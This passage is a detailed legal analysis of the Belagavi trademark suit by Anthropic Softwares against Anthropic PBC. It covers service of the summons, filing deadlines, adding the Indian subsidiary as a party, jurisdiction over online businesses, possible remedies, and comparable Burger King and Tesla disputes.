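Anthropic PBC may not have ignored the court, though press accounts said it had failed to appear. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can go ahead without a defendant only on proof that the defendant duly received the summons, and otherwise has to issue another one. Nayak issued another one, so the court probably had no proof that the January summons had reached the company in San Francisco. The judge had allowed only 30 days, and formal delivery to the United States usually takes longer.

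According to Pratap, the judge noted that the company now had an office in Bengaluru and directed the new summons to its officers there. The office had opened that same day, and serving the company there must have seemed quicker and easier.

The plaintiff may have had a better way to serve Anthropic PBC. As Patel pointed out that morning, the hearing coincided with an appearance by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the India AI Impact Summit. India's Code of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff serve a corporation by serving a director or other principal officer, so handing the papers to Amodei in India might have been enough. No report suggests that the plaintiff tried this.

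### Why Anthropic India could refuse the summons

On 9 March a lawyer appeared, but only for the subsidiary, Anthropic India. uday's *Belagavi Startup and Global AI Firm Face Off in Court* gives the fullest account of the hearing. Tejas C. Shetty, for Anthropic India, argued that the court had meant the summons for Anthropic PBC, and that a separate Indian company could neither accept it nor represent its parent. Satish Karale, for the plaintiff, replied that the case involved both companies because both used the name.

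Reports differ on whom the court had summoned. According to an ANI report in Lokmat Times, the court summoned the subsidiary, Anthropic India. According to Pratap's account, written when the judge made the order, it summoned the American company's officers at a Bengaluru address. Pratap's version is more likely, because Shetty's objection makes little sense if the summons named Anthropic India.

On that version, the objection was a good one. The Code offers several ways to serve an absent company through somebody else, and none fits well:

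- A plaintiff can serve an agent whom the defendant has authorized to accept court papers. Nobody has reported that Anthropic India had such authority.
- A plaintiff can serve a manager or agent who runs the defendant's business, but only if that person does so within the local limits of the court that issued the summons. Bengaluru is outside the limits of a court in Belagavi.
- A plaintiff can leave the papers at a corporation's registered office, or at its place of business if it has no registered office. Anthropic PBC has a registered office in the United States.

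The Companies Act also requires foreign companies that open a place of business in India to name someone living there who will accept legal papers for them. A foreign company that sets up a subsidiary instead usually avoids this requirement, because the subsidiary is an Indian company.

Serving a foreign company can be easier under other countries' rules. In *Volkswagen v Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to serve the German carmaker by serving its American subsidiary. Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent for service, whatever the two companies had agreed, so no document had to go abroad and the Hague Convention didn't apply. An Indian lawyer could cite the case, but the decision depended on Illinois law, and the Indian Code has no equally broad rule.

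Nayak ordered a fresh summons to Anthropic PBC's American address and adjourned the case to 23 March. According to uday, the plaintiff was to take "appropriate legal steps" by then, which presumably meant applying to add the subsidiary. Lokmat Times instead says the next hearing was for detailed argument from the defendant. There seems to be no published account of what happened on 23 March.

Mulla said after the March hearing that the defendants were using technical objections to draw the case out. Anthropic PBC knew about the suit by then, since its subsidiary had sent a lawyer to court. It could have instructed its own lawyer and avoided several months of delay. But a foreign defendant is entitled to insist on proper service, and large companies often do, because appearing early gains them little. The plaintiff had also taken a risk by relying on a Bengaluru address, although it had known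 since January that Anthropic PBC was in San Francisco.

### How an Indian summons reaches San Francisco

The Hague Service Convention of 1965 sets up an official channel for sending court papers from one member country to another. The United States is a member, and the treaty has applied to India since 2007. Each member names a central authority to receive requests. In the United States this is the Department of Justice, which uses a private contractor to deliver the papers.

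A request from Belagavi would go through these steps:

1. The plaintiff prepares two sets of the summons and the plaint, and completes the treaty's standard form.
2. The court sends the request to the American authority, usually by way of India's law ministry.
3. The contractor delivers the papers to Anthropic PBC as it would deliver an American summons, for example by handing them to the agent the company has appointed to receive them.
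4. The American side completes a certificate stating when, where and how it delivered the papers and who took them, or explaining why it couldn't deliver them.
5. The certificate goes back to India, where the judge can rely on it as proof of service.

The Department of Justice doesn't consider whether the suit has merit. The treaty allows a country to refuse a valid request only if complying would harm its sovereignty or security, and a trademark claim against a private company wouldn't. The process still tends to take months because the papers pass through several offices in each direction.

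Sending the summons by courier might have been faster. India's Code allows a court to send a summons by post, approved courier or email to a defendant abroad who has no agent in India to accept it. In *Water Splash v Menon* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that the Convention permits service by post if the law of the court hearing the case authorizes it and the receiving country hasn't objected. The United States hasn't objected, but India has objected to foreign litigants posting papers into India, and some lawyers think a country's objection should also limit what its own litigants can post abroad. A cautious plaintiff would therefore prefer the official channel, since a defendant with good lawyers would challenge anything else.

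Under the treaty, a judge also generally can't give judgment in a defendant's absence without evidence that the papers arrived in time for it to prepare a defense. India has adopted an exception that lets its judges go ahead without a certificate if at least six months have passed since the request went out and the court has made every reasonable effort to get one. If the request left Belagavi in mid-March, Anthropic PBC couldn't safely have counted on delay beyond mid-September.

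The judge could still grant an interim injunction, because the Convention expressly allows provisional orders in urgent cases before service is complete. But Nayak had already declined in January to make one without notice.

### When was the written statement due?

A defendant in an Indian commercial suit has 30 days from service of the summons to file its written statement. The court can allow more time, up to 120 days from service, if it records its reasons and makes the defendant pay costs. After 120 days the defendant loses the right to file one. In an ordinary civil suit, courts have some freedom to accept a late statement.

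The Supreme Court applied the commercial rule strictly in *SCG Contracts v K.S. Chamankar* (2019). The defendant had asked the trial court to reject the plaint, and filed its written statement about a month after the 120-day deadline. The Court held that the trial court couldn't accept the statement, and that the pending application hadn't extended the deadline. So Anthropic PBC couldn't have put off its defense by first disputing whether the Belagavi court could hear the case.

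A defendant's time to respond starts when it is served, even if it already knew about the suit. This made the argument over the Bengaluru summons more important than it looked. If delivering that summons had counted as service on Anthropic PBC, the company would have had until early July at the latest to respond. The dates below are illustrative, because no report gives the date of service.

| If service took effect on | First deadline (30 days) | Final deadline (120 days) |
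|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026, when Anthropic India appeared | 8 April | 7 July |
| 30 June 2026 | 30 July | 28 October |
| 31 August 2026 | 30 September | 29 December |

Ghosh reported the written statement on 23 October. If Anthropic PBC filed it in the few days before that, the filing was in time only if the company had been served in the last week of June or later. That fits an appearance by August. But the company may have filed weeks before anyone reported it, in which case it could have been served earlier.

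No one has reported that the plaintiff objected to the written statement as late. Its lawyers would surely have objected if they had grounds, because excluding the statement would be a great advantage. Even if the court excluded it, the plaintiff wouldn't win automatically, because the judge could still require it to prove its early use of the name, and Anthropic PBC could still cross-examine its witnesses.

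### Can the plaintiff add Anthropic India to the suit?

On 10 March Mulla, the plaintiff's founder, told IANS that the plaintiff had already added the US company to the suit. In Lokmat Times' *Trademark row* (2026), Mulla says that "we were able to implead [add] them successfully" and that both companies would have to appear from the next hearing.

Mulla's account of Anthropic India being added to the suit was almost certainly premature. uday's report on the same hearing says the plaintiff still intended to file an amended plaint that would formally add the subsidiary, and Patel reports that in June the subsidiary was still arguing that it didn't belong in the suit. Mulla may have mistaken the judge's permission to apply for permission to add the company. Adding the subsidiary wouldn't have brought in the US parent, which still had to receive its own summons.

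The plaintiff left the subsidiary out at first because, as Mulla told IANS, it did not yet exist when the suit was filed.

The Code lets a judge add a party at any stage if it ought to have been in the suit from the start, or if the court may need it there to settle all the questions in the suit "effectually and completely". Indian courts call a party "necessary" if the court can't make an effective order without it, and "proper" if its presence isn't essential but would help the court reach a complete decision. In *Kasturi v Iyyamperumal* (2005), the Supreme Court said that a party is necessary only if the plaintiff has a right to some relief against it and the court can't make an effective decree in its absence.

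*Kasturi* was a dispute over a contract to sell land. Outsiders who claimed the land for themselves wanted to join the suit, and the buyer, who was the plaintiff, objected. The Court kept them out, partly because plaintiffs can generally choose whom to sue. In Belagavi the plaintiff wants the extra party, so the same principle works in its favor, though the judge can still refuse.

Anthropic India is probably not a necessary party to most of the suit. Anthropic PBC provides Claude, and a court could order it to stop using the name Anthropic in India even if the subsidiary were not a party. But the plaintiff would need Anthropic India as a party to get an order changing the subsidiary's own corporate name, which includes "Anthropic". At the least, Anthropic India looks like a proper party, because the questions of who used the name first and whether customers are confused would be the same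 for both companies.

Shetty's main argument doesn't seem to meet this test. Company law does treat a parent and its subsidiary as different legal persons, each with its own property, contracts and debts. The principle goes back to *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which the House of Lords held that a bootmaker wasn't liable for the debts of a company he owned almost entirely. The Supreme Court of India applied it to a wholly owned subsidiary in *Balwant Rai Saluja v Air India* (2014), where workers in a canteen run by an Air India subsidiary asked to be treated as the airline's employees. The Court refused, saying that judges should look behind a company's separate status only where someone has set the company up as a sham to escape liability.

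Because the two companies are legally separate, a court shouldn't hold Anthropic India liable for what Anthropic PBC did before January 2026. But being separate doesn't excuse Anthropic India from answering for its own use of the name, which the plaintiff objects to. The argument that the companies are separate helped Anthropic India refuse its parent's summons. If anything, it is also a reason to add Anthropic India as a defendant, since there would be no need to add it if the two were legally the same.

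Anthropic India's better argument, as Lokmat Times reports from the March hearing, is that it has no direct connection with the claims in the original suit. That was true of the plaint as it stood. The plaintiff would have to amend it to say what Anthropic India has done, such as signing leases, hiring staff or approaching customers under the name. If the amended plaint only alleged that Anthropic India belongs to Anthropic PBC, a judge could reasonably leave the subsidiary out.

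Refusing to add Anthropic India to the suit might not save much time, because the plaintiff could sue it separately over the same name and ask the court to hear the two cases together. If the judge adds the subsidiary, the suit against it legally begins only when it receives its own summons, and it gets its own 30 to 120 days to answer. No outlet has reported how the judge ruled. Ghosh wrote in October only that the subsidiary "had previously resisted" being included, which could mean that it lost the argument or that the press had stopped covering the dispute.

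### Did the written statement contradict earlier testimony?

In its written statement, Anthropic PBC acknowledged that it has a wholly owned Indian subsidiary. Ghosh, drawing on a report in The Hindu, covered this under a headline that said the makers of Claude had been caught lying in court. The article itself is much more careful. It says that a company can own a subsidiary and still be legally separate from it, and that there was no confirmed finding of deliberate dishonesty.

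Whether there was a contradiction depends on what the companies had denied. According to Mulla, Anthropic India had earlier argued that it was a separate legal entity, and its managing director, Irina Ghose, had sworn in an affidavit that it did not directly or indirectly promote Anthropic PBC's business.

The first statement is consistent with the written statement, because even a wholly owned subsidiary is a separate legal entity. Anthropic India also doesn't seem to have hidden the relationship. Lokmat Times summarizes its lawyer as arguing in March that although it was a subsidiary of the American company, it was a separate entity. The reporter might have added the "although" clause, but if the summary is right, the lawyer told the court in March that Anthropic India was a subsidiary, which headlines presented as an admission in October.

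Anthropic PBC also had little choice but to acknowledge that it owned Anthropic India. A written statement has to answer the plaintiff's allegations one by one, and the court can treat any allegation the defendant doesn't deny as admitted. Denying ownership would have been absurd after the company had publicly opened an office in Bengaluru.

The affidavit is more of a problem, if Mulla describes it accurately. When Anthropic announced that it had hired Irina Ghose as "Managing Director of India", it said it was preparing to open its first office there. In February, in a passage about its growing presence in India, it described "our new Bengaluru office" as led by Ghose. Most readers would take this to mean that the Indian operation exists at least partly to promote the parent's business. It is hard to see how a subsidiary under the same managing director could do nothing to promote that business,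 even indirectly.

That tension, however, is between the affidavit and Anthropic PBC's own announcements, and it existed months before the written statement. Anthropic PBC can acknowledge that it owns a company without saying what the company does.

The denial may have an innocent explanation. Irina Ghose may hold one post with the parent and another with the subsidiary, and may have sworn only to what the subsidiary does. Nobody has reported when she signed the affidavit, and the subsidiary may have done almost no business by then. Or the affidavit may have made a narrower claim, for example that Anthropic India doesn't sell Claude or sign contracts with customers. Foreign technology companies often set up Indian subsidiaries that provide research or support to the parent for a fee while the parent does the selling. Such an arrangement would fit a denial that the subsidiary sells Claude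 much better than a denial that it promotes the parent's business "indirectly".

The only public description of the affidavit comes from Mulla, who is on the other side of the case and may have left out a qualification. The affidavit's exact words matter more than anything in the written statement. Anthropic PBC doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the accusation.

Other documents would help test the reported denial. An Indian company has to file a memorandum with the companies registry stating the business it was formed to do, and anyone can buy a copy. If Anthropic India's memorandum lists marketing its parent's products, the denial would look weaker, though companies often list activities they never take up. Invoices to Indian customers would show which company bills them. The subsidiary's accounts would show whether its income comes from customers or from its parent. But a company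 formed in late January 2026 can run its first financial year to March 2027, so it might not have to file accounts until around the end of 2027.

If the judge adds Anthropic India to the suit, the plaintiff could get some of this sooner, because the rules for commercial suits require each party to disclose the relevant documents it holds, including ones that hurt its case. A contract in which Anthropic PBC pays its subsidiary to market Claude would be very hard to reconcile with the affidavit as Mulla describes it.

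Lying in an affidavit is a crime in India, but a litigant generally can't prosecute an opponent for it directly. The plaintiff would have to ask the court to look into the matter, and the court would decide whether to complain to a criminal magistrate. The Supreme Court said in *Chajoo Ram v Radhey Shyam* (1971) that courts should allow such prosecutions only where the falsehood appears deliberate and a conviction is reasonably likely. The public evidence falls well short of that standard, and nobody has reported that the plaintiff asked the court to look into the matter.

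### The position in early December

The written statement is the latest reported step in the suit. Hearings may well have taken place in November without press coverage, as apparently happened on 23 March.

The court has probably not restrained Anthropic PBC in the meantime. On 3 December, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported that the company would launch an AI lab in India in early 2027, working with public and nonprofit institutions on government services, health, agriculture and cyber defence. A company ordered to stop using its name in India would be unlikely to announce a new lab there under that name.

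## Can a court in Belagavi hear the case?

The Belagavi court can probably hear the passing-off claim if people in the area were paying for Claude when the suit began. No report says that the plaintiff has produced evidence of such customers. A plaintiff with a registered trademark might not need that evidence, because it can sue for infringement where it does business.

Ghosh gives the only published account of Anthropic PBC's objection. In submissions made before its written statement, the company argued that "a competent court elsewhere" should hear the case. Ghosh doesn't name the other court or give the company's reasons, and reports no ruling as of 23 October.

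Anthropic PBC most likely means Bengaluru, where it has its Indian office. Delhi is less likely because no report connects it with this dispute, though it is a popular venue for trademark suits. An American court is even less likely, because trademark rights are national and a judge in California would have little reason to decide who owns a name in India.

Under section 21 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant has to object to the place of suing at the earliest opportunity, or an appeal court won't consider the objection. Anthropic PBC seems to have objected in time.

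### Suing at home

Under section 134(2) of the Trade Marks Act, owners of a registered trademark can sue for infringement in the district where they live or carry on business, even if the infringement happened elsewhere. Thyagarajan explains in *A vodka label and a WhatsApp order* that copyright owners have a similar right, and that both rights add to the ordinary rules on where to sue.

The plaintiff's only known place of business is in Belagavi. If it had a registered trademark, section 134(2) would let it sue for infringement there without showing that Anthropic PBC had any customers in the city. But its only reported trademark application was still pending when it sued. Section 134(2) doesn't cover passing off, and the omission looks deliberate because the preceding subsection mentions passing off.

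The Supreme Court limited the right to sue at home in *Indian Performing Rights Society v Sanjay Dalia* (2015). The society, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued in Delhi, where it had a branch, although its head office and the alleged infringement were both in Mumbai. The Court held that a plaintiff can't sue at a distant branch office when the dispute arose where it has its head office. Parliament had wanted to spare owners from having to travel to sue, but the society was using the rule to make its opponent travel.

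*Sanjay Dalia* does not prevent a company from suing where it has its only office, and no report mentions a second office for Anthropic Softwares. If the company turned out to have a branch in Bengaluru, Anthropic PBC could argue that the dispute arose there and that, under *Sanjay Dalia*, the company should sue there. The Delhi High Court considered a similar question in an appeal by a company that had its head office in Delhi and a smaller office where the dispute arose.

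A registration granted now would be of limited help to the plaintiff. In *Dhodha House v S.K. Maingi* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who combines different claims in one suit must show that the court has jurisdiction over each of them. The Belagavi court could therefore hear an infringement claim but not the passing-off claim. That would leave the plaintiff there with only the infringement claim, which it can't win while Anthropic PBC's own registrations stand.

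In January, the judge described the plaintiff's mark as registered, which could complicate this. When a defendant objects to jurisdiction at the outset, a court normally assumes that the facts in the plaint are true, as the Supreme Court said in *Exphar v Eupharma* (2004). If the plaint claims a registration, the objection to the infringement claim might not succeed until the plaintiff has to prove that the registration exists.

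### Where a passing-off claim belongs

Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff sue where the defendant carries on business, or where the cause of action arose "wholly or in part". The cause of action is the set of facts the plaintiff must prove to win.

The defendant's place of business doesn't give a court in Belagavi jurisdiction. For this purpose, a corporation carries on business at its main office in India, and the relevant date is when the suit began. Supreme Today AI lists the suit as number 2 of 2026, so the plaintiff probably filed it in early January, some weeks before the Bengaluru office opened. Anthropic PBC had no office in India at that time, so this part of section 20 didn't give courts in Bengaluru jurisdiction either.

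Anthropic PBC would also have to be careful about relying on the office now. If the office belongs to Anthropic India, which insists it is a separate company, a court could hardly treat it as Anthropic PBC's own place of business. Anthropic PBC could instead argue that the cause of action arose in Bengaluru, where it had at least one large customer before the suit.

Adding Anthropic India to the suit would bring in a defendant located in Bengaluru, but the plaintiff could still sue in Belagavi if part of the cause of action arose there.

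The plaintiff's simplest argument, that the harm happened in Belagavi because its office is there, probably isn't enough. Every business suffers its losses at its own office, so if this were enough, any business could sue for passing off at home and section 134(2) would add almost nothing. The plaintiff needs to connect Anthropic PBC's own conduct with Belagavi. Since the company works mostly online, this means showing what it did there through its website.

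### The test for websites

The leading case on websites is *Banyan Tree v Murali Krishna Reddy*, which the Delhi High Court decided in 2009. A Singapore hotel company objected to a property project in Hyderabad called Banyan Tree Retreat. Neither side was based in Delhi, but people there could visit the project's website.

The judges held that this didn't give them jurisdiction, even if visitors could interact with the site. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant used its website to target people in the court's area for commercial transactions, and that this harmed the plaintiff there. The plaintiff can't create the connection by placing a single order itself, and has to show a genuine sale to somebody else.

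The Belagavi company meets the requirement of local harm better than the hotel company did, because it does business in the place where it sued. Targeting is harder to prove. Anthropic PBC clearly targets India. Lakshmi T reports that Anthropic offers Claude from rented computing capacity inside the country and has hired a head of applied AI for India. Anthropic has also described work with the EkStep Foundation on public services and farming. But most of this happened after the suit began, and none of it singles out Belagavi.

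Anthropic PBC can argue that a company selling to a whole country doesn't target any particular city. But the same argument would apply to every city in India. If courts accepted it, a foreign company without an Indian office could sell throughout the country, and no Indian court could hear a passing-off claim against it.

Indian courts have generally avoided that result. In *World Wrestling Entertainment v Reshma Collection* (2014), the Delhi High Court reasoned that when a customer in Delhi orders from a website and the seller accepts, they make the contract in Delhi. The court was deciding whether the American plaintiff did business in Delhi, but the same reasoning would make a Claude subscription bought in Belagavi a sale in Belagavi.

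Claude very probably had some subscribers in Belagavi. Visvesvaraya Technological University, to which most of Karnataka's engineering colleges are affiliated, is headquartered there, and Indians use Claude heavily for programming. Anthropic PBC's billing records should give at least a rough number.

| Evidence | Would it support jurisdiction in Belagavi? |
|---|---|
| People there can open Claude's website | Not by itself |
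| One of the plaintiff's employees buys a subscription for the lawsuit | Almost certainly not |
| Local people were paying for Claude before January 2026 | Probably |
| A local school bought Claude believing that it came from the plaintiff | Yes, and it would also help prove passing off |
| Anthropic PBC announces an office in Bengaluru | Hardly, since it concerns another city |

The plaintiff's known evidence is mostly of the last kind. A plaintiff can sue over a threatened wrong, and a threat to sell somewhere can sometimes give the local court jurisdiction. But actual sales in Belagavi would be a firmer basis.

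### Disagreement in Delhi

Delhi judges have recently disagreed about how strong the local connection must be. In *Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd. versus Artura Pharmaceuticals P. Ltd*, Karia (2025) refused to send a trademark suit away at an early stage. According to IP Helpdesk's *Territorial Jurisdiction in a IPR Suit is a Mixed Question of Fact* (2025), the judge thought, based on the online activity the plaintiff cited, that part of the cause of action might have arisen in Delhi. As the title indicates, jurisdiction depended partly on facts the parties had yet to prove.

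A year later, on 3 November, another judge of the same court was much stricter. Kaurav (2026), in *Abd Maestro Private Limited vs Great Galleon Ventures Ltd*, dealt with a dispute between a company in Mumbai and one in Indore, neither near Delhi. Thyagarajan reports that the judge returned the plaints in 17 intellectual property suits in a single 246-page ruling. One suit involved face washes that an investigator had ordered on WhatsApp. In another, over an online broadcast, the judge accepted that the case was connected with Delhi but still told the plaintiff to sue elsewhere.

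The broadcast ruling is the most useful to Anthropic PBC, which could argue that the dispute belongs in Bengaluru even if a few people in Belagavi pay for Claude. But section 20 requires only that part of the cause of action arise in the court's area, and Thyagarajan questions whether a judge can require more.

Justice Kaurav's main concern also doesn't arise in the Belagavi case. Jha, in *Delhi High Court questions itself for entertaining IP cases with trivial links*, reports the judge's view that Delhi's dominance in intellectual property cases shouldn't hold back courts elsewhere, and a Belagavi company that sues in Belagavi doesn't add to that dominance.

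Three other Delhi judges heard a separate reference on territorial jurisdiction and reserved their verdict on 6 November. Their decision could weaken the basis of Justice Kaurav's ruling, but it won't bind a court in Karnataka.

### When the judge might decide

No ruling on the objection has been reported. If it depends on where Claude's customers were, the judge may want evidence before deciding it. In November 2024, when OpenAI objected to ANI's copyright suit on territorial grounds, the Delhi High Court postponed the question until OpenAI had filed its written statement. According to CMS, the issues the court then framed included whether Indian courts had jurisdiction.

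Faisal reports that OpenAI, in its challenge to the July ruling on training abroad, argues that merely accessing content isn't a breach of copyright. A similar argument wouldn't help Anthropic PBC much, because a trademark misleads customers only when they see it. The alleged wrong therefore happens where the customers are, whereas a company can train a model without anyone in India noticing.

If the Belagavi judge rejects the objection, Anthropic PBC will have few ways to challenge the decision immediately. Under Section 8 of the Commercial Courts Act, a defendant generally has to raise the objection in an appeal against the final judgment. Anthropic PBC would then have to show that trying the case in the wrong place had caused a failure of justice, which would be difficult for a company that can afford lawyers in either city.

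### What happens if the objection succeeds

The judge would return the plaint (the written claim) so the plaintiff could file it in the proper court. The judge would write the reasons on it but wouldn't decide who used the name first or whether anyone was confused, so Anthropic PBC couldn't treat the result as a ruling that it may use the name.

The new court would start from the beginning. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *EXL Careers v Frankfinn Aviation* (2020), where a suit had made considerable progress in Gurgaon before it had to move. A return in Belagavi would therefore waste less work if it came before the witnesses gave evidence. Under the Limitation Act, time spent in the wrong court does not count towards the deadline for suing if the plaintiff acted diligently and in good faith.

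The plaintiff could avoid repeating the worst of the delay by naming the new court under Order VII, rule 10A of the Code and asking the Belagavi judge to fix a date for both sides to appear there. The judge's notice of that date normally serves as the summons, so there should be no need to send papers to San Francisco again. If the judge grants the request, the plaintiff loses its right to appeal to the Karnataka High Court against the return of the plaint.

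Anthropic Softwares could also improve the plaint before filing it again. In *Hanamanthappa v Chandrashekharappa* (1997), the Supreme Court treated a plaint that the plaintiff had amended after its return as a fresh one. Anthropic Softwares could name Anthropic India as a defendant from the start and describe what both companies have done since the office opened. It might have to justify skipping mediation again, or try mediation before refiling.

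Moving the case to Bengaluru would mean lawyers and witnesses travelling about 500 kilometres, a real expense for a company whose founders say they have never drawn salaries. Otherwise, the plaintiff might lose little by agreeing to the move. It has no reported injunction to give up, and Anthropic PBC's Indian business has a much clearer connection to Bengaluru than to Belagavi.

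## What could the court order, and how have similar disputes gone?

The Belagavi court could dismiss the suit, award money, or restrict Anthropic PBC's use of its name, with restrictions ranging from a website notice to a ban throughout India. The plaintiff has said it would accept sharing the name. In the four most comparable disputes, two in India and two in the United States, courts mostly issued interim orders favoring whoever had used the name first. Only one of the four has gone to judgment after a full suit, and both sides in that dispute may use the same name for now.

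### What each outcome would require

The judge could dismiss the suit if the plaintiff fails to prove that it had early customers or that confusion is likely. Anthropic PBC could then keep using the name, and so could the plaintiff, unless Anthropic PBC won a claim of its own. The plaintiff would probably also have to pay some of the other side's legal costs, as the loser of an Indian commercial suit generally does, and for such a small company that could be the worst part of losing. The plaintiff would have 60 days to appeal to the Karnataka High Court.

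If the plaintiff wins, section 135 of the Trade Marks Act lets it choose either damages, which compensate for its own losses, or an account of profits, which takes what the defendant earned by using the name. Damages would require before-and-after accounts, and none are public yet.

An account of profits would probably yield little, even against a rich defendant. The plaintiff could claim only profits that came from the misuse of the name, and hardly anyone in India subscribes to Claude because of a software company in Belagavi. Anthropic PBC also lost $41.97 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The court would look at Indian sales alone, so that loss wouldn't rule out an award, but it would make profits harder to find.

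Section 135 also limits damages in a passing-off case to a nominal sum if the defendant had no reason to know of the plaintiff's mark when it started using its own, and stopped as soon as it found out. Anthropic PBC could plausibly meet the first condition, but it can't meet the second because it has kept using the name since learning of the suit.

A full injunction would require Anthropic PBC to remove the name from everything it shows Indian customers, including its website, invoices, advertisements and app-store listings. Companies sometimes trade under a different name in one country. Burger King's Australian franchisee has called its restaurants Hungry Jack's since 1971 because a takeaway in Adelaide was already called Burger King. But that business started under the new name, whereas Anthropic PBC would have to change a name its customers already know. No order against the company could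 stop Indians from seeing "Anthropic" in foreign news and research papers.

If Anthropic PBC disobeyed an order, the court could seize its property in India and, in principle, detain its directors. Much of the group's property in India may belong to Anthropic India, a separate company, which gives the plaintiff another reason to want the subsidiary in the suit.

Judges can also write narrower orders. Each of these would deal with a different kind of harm:

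| Order | What Anthropic PBC would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | State on its Indian pages that it has no connection with the Belagavi company | Many customers wouldn't read it |
| Limit by product | Stop using the name for school software | Teachers can use a general-purpose chatbot for school work anyway |
| Changed trading name | Use a longer or different name in India | People would probably shorten a longer name to "Anthropic" |
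| Limit by region | Stop using the name where the plaintiff has customers | An online service can't easily have one name in Karnataka and another in Delhi |

A disclaimer would cost almost nothing and would address the plaintiff's fear that people think the American company has replaced it. It would do little to help schools find the plaintiff's website unless it included a link. The limit by product fits the plaintiff's likely evidence best, but the judge would have to define "school software" carefully, because a tutoring product built on Claude is harder to separate from Claude than administration software is.

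### The sum claimed and the value of an injunction

IANS puts Anthropic PBC's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. The plaintiff is claiming ₹1 crore, about $110,000, which is less than two minutes of revenue at that rate.

Court fees in India generally rise with the amount claimed, so plaintiffs who mainly want an injunction often ask for a modest sum. Burger King Corporation, a global chain, asked for only ₹20 lakh (₹2 million) in its Indian suit over its name. The small claim in this case therefore doesn't mean that the plaintiff puts little value on the name.

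The cost of an injunction depends on how much business Anthropic PBC has in India, which is hard to estimate from outside. *Anthropic Appoints Irina Ghose as Managing Director for India*, an article from India's accountancy institute (ICAI), calls India the company's second-largest market. But the company's own claim was about consumer use of Claude, and many of those users may pay nothing.

Suppose India brings in just 1% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $326 million a year at the early 2026 rate. The company could still sell Claude under an injunction against the name. But if changing the name reduced that revenue by 2% for a year, the company would lose about $6.5 million, some 60 times the damages claimed. Even if the chance of such an injunction were only 5%, the expected loss would be about three times the claim, before counting the cost of rebranding. The 1%, 2% and 5% are guesses,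 but the injunction would still be the larger risk if they were somewhat too high.

Anthropic PBC filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026, while the suit was still open. It is unconfirmed whether its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mentions the case. The risk factors begin on page 26, and a prospectus normally has a separate section on legal proceedings.

American rules require a company to describe lawsuits that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They exempt a suit that is mainly about damages if the sum is no more than a tenth of the company's current assets. The plaintiff also wants an injunction, so the exemption may not apply, but the company's lawyers could still have judged the case immaterial. Leaving it out would be some evidence that they consider the risk small. Including it would tell us less about their view, since companies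 often list remote risks to guard against later shareholder complaints.

### Burger King in Pune

The American chain Burger King dates from 1954, but an unrelated restaurant in Pune used the name in India first. The chain sued the restaurant's owners, Anahita and Shapoor Irani, in 2011. Free Press Journal's *Burger King Moves Bombay HC After Losing Legal Battle In Pune Court* reports that the Pune court found the restaurant had used the name since 1991-92, while the chain opened restaurants in India only in 2014. The court dismissed the suit on 16 July 2024.

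The two sides also disagreed about registration. Bar and Bench reports that the chain claimed an Indian registration from 1979, but that the Pune court counted from 2006, when the chain registered the name for restaurant services. India didn't register trademarks for services until 2003, so the 1979 registration must have been for goods. What a registration covers could also matter in Belagavi, where a registration for one kind of software or service might not defeat earlier use for another.

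The Pune restaurant won the suit but spent much of the dispute under interim orders. Sahyaja MS (2024), in *Bombay HC Grants Interim Relief to Burger King in Trademark Suit*, reports that the Burger King chain said it had held an injunction since 28 January 2012. In August 2024, weeks after the chain lost, the Bombay High Court suspended the Pune court's decision. According to Storyboard18, on 2 December the High Court barred the restaurant from using the name during the appeal, extending the 2012 order.

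The Supreme Court suspended that bar on 7 March 2025. RegisterKaro, a company that sells business-registration services, writes that the Court was concerned about disproportionate harm to a restaurant with only two outlets. But the order, the Supreme Court of India's *Anahita Irani & Anr. versus Burger King Corporation* (2025), gives no reason for suspending the bar. The judges mentioned the chain's loss in the suit only when explaining why the High Court should decide the appeal quickly. RegisterKaro reports that the appeal was still pending as of May 2026.

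The Pune court's ruling would encourage Anthropic Softwares, since a local business with proof of earlier Indian use defeated a far more famous one. But the Iranis were defendants who won the right to keep their own sign up, and the chain went on opening restaurants across India. Anthropic Softwares is asking for much more, because it wants to stop the larger company. The Iranis also had about two decades of trade behind them when the chain sued, while Anthropic Softwares has yet to show that it had any before 2021.

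### Tesla and Tesla Power

In *Tesla Inc vs Tesla Power India Private Limited & Ors* (2025), the American company told the Delhi High Court that it adopted the name Tesla in 2003 and has used it in trade since July 2006. Its Indian registrations date from December 2013 onwards. Tesla Power, a battery seller based in Gurugram, near Delhi, applied for its own marks later. When the trademark registry objected in February 2021 that Tesla already had the name, Tesla Power replied that the two companies served different customers. Tesla says this proves that Tesla Power knew about Tesla before starting to use the name.

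Tesla sued the Indian company Tesla Power in May 2024. At the outset Tesla Power promised not to make electric vehicles, and not to sell other companies' vehicles under the Tesla name. Within a month Tesla complained that the company was breaking its promise, which Tesla Power denied.

Tesla also had evidence of confusion of a kind that the Belagavi company has not made public. It told the court that the Indian government had sent it a notice about something Tesla Power had failed to do, that a newspaper had illustrated a story about Tesla Power with Tesla's logo, and that people had approached staff at its Indian subsidiary about charging stations that Tesla Power had announced. In each incident, someone mistook one company for the other, which was not the case with the misdirected emails in Belagavi.

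On 24 November 2025, about 18 months after Tesla sued Tesla Power India, Justice Tejas Karia granted an interim injunction. Rediff's *HC bars Indian firm from using Tesla trademark* (2025) says the order bars the Indian company from using "Tesla Power" and "Tesla Power USA" in any form. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Tesla Inc v Tesla Power India Pvt Ltd & Ors* (2025), a law firm's note, lists the products covered, including electric vehicles, car batteries and inverters. The judge thought the company had adopted the name dishonestly to benefit from Tesla's reputation, according to Kakkar's *HC bars Gurugram company from using Tesla's brand name* (2025).

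The order of events weakens any comparison Anthropic PBC might draw between itself and Tesla, another famous American technology company with an obscure namesake in India. Tesla was already world-famous when Tesla Power chose its name, whereas Anthropic Softwares chose its name four years before Anthropic PBC existed. There is also no sign that either company called Anthropic acted dishonestly, so neither side can rely on the strongest reason for the Tesla order.

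### Two American orders against OpenAI

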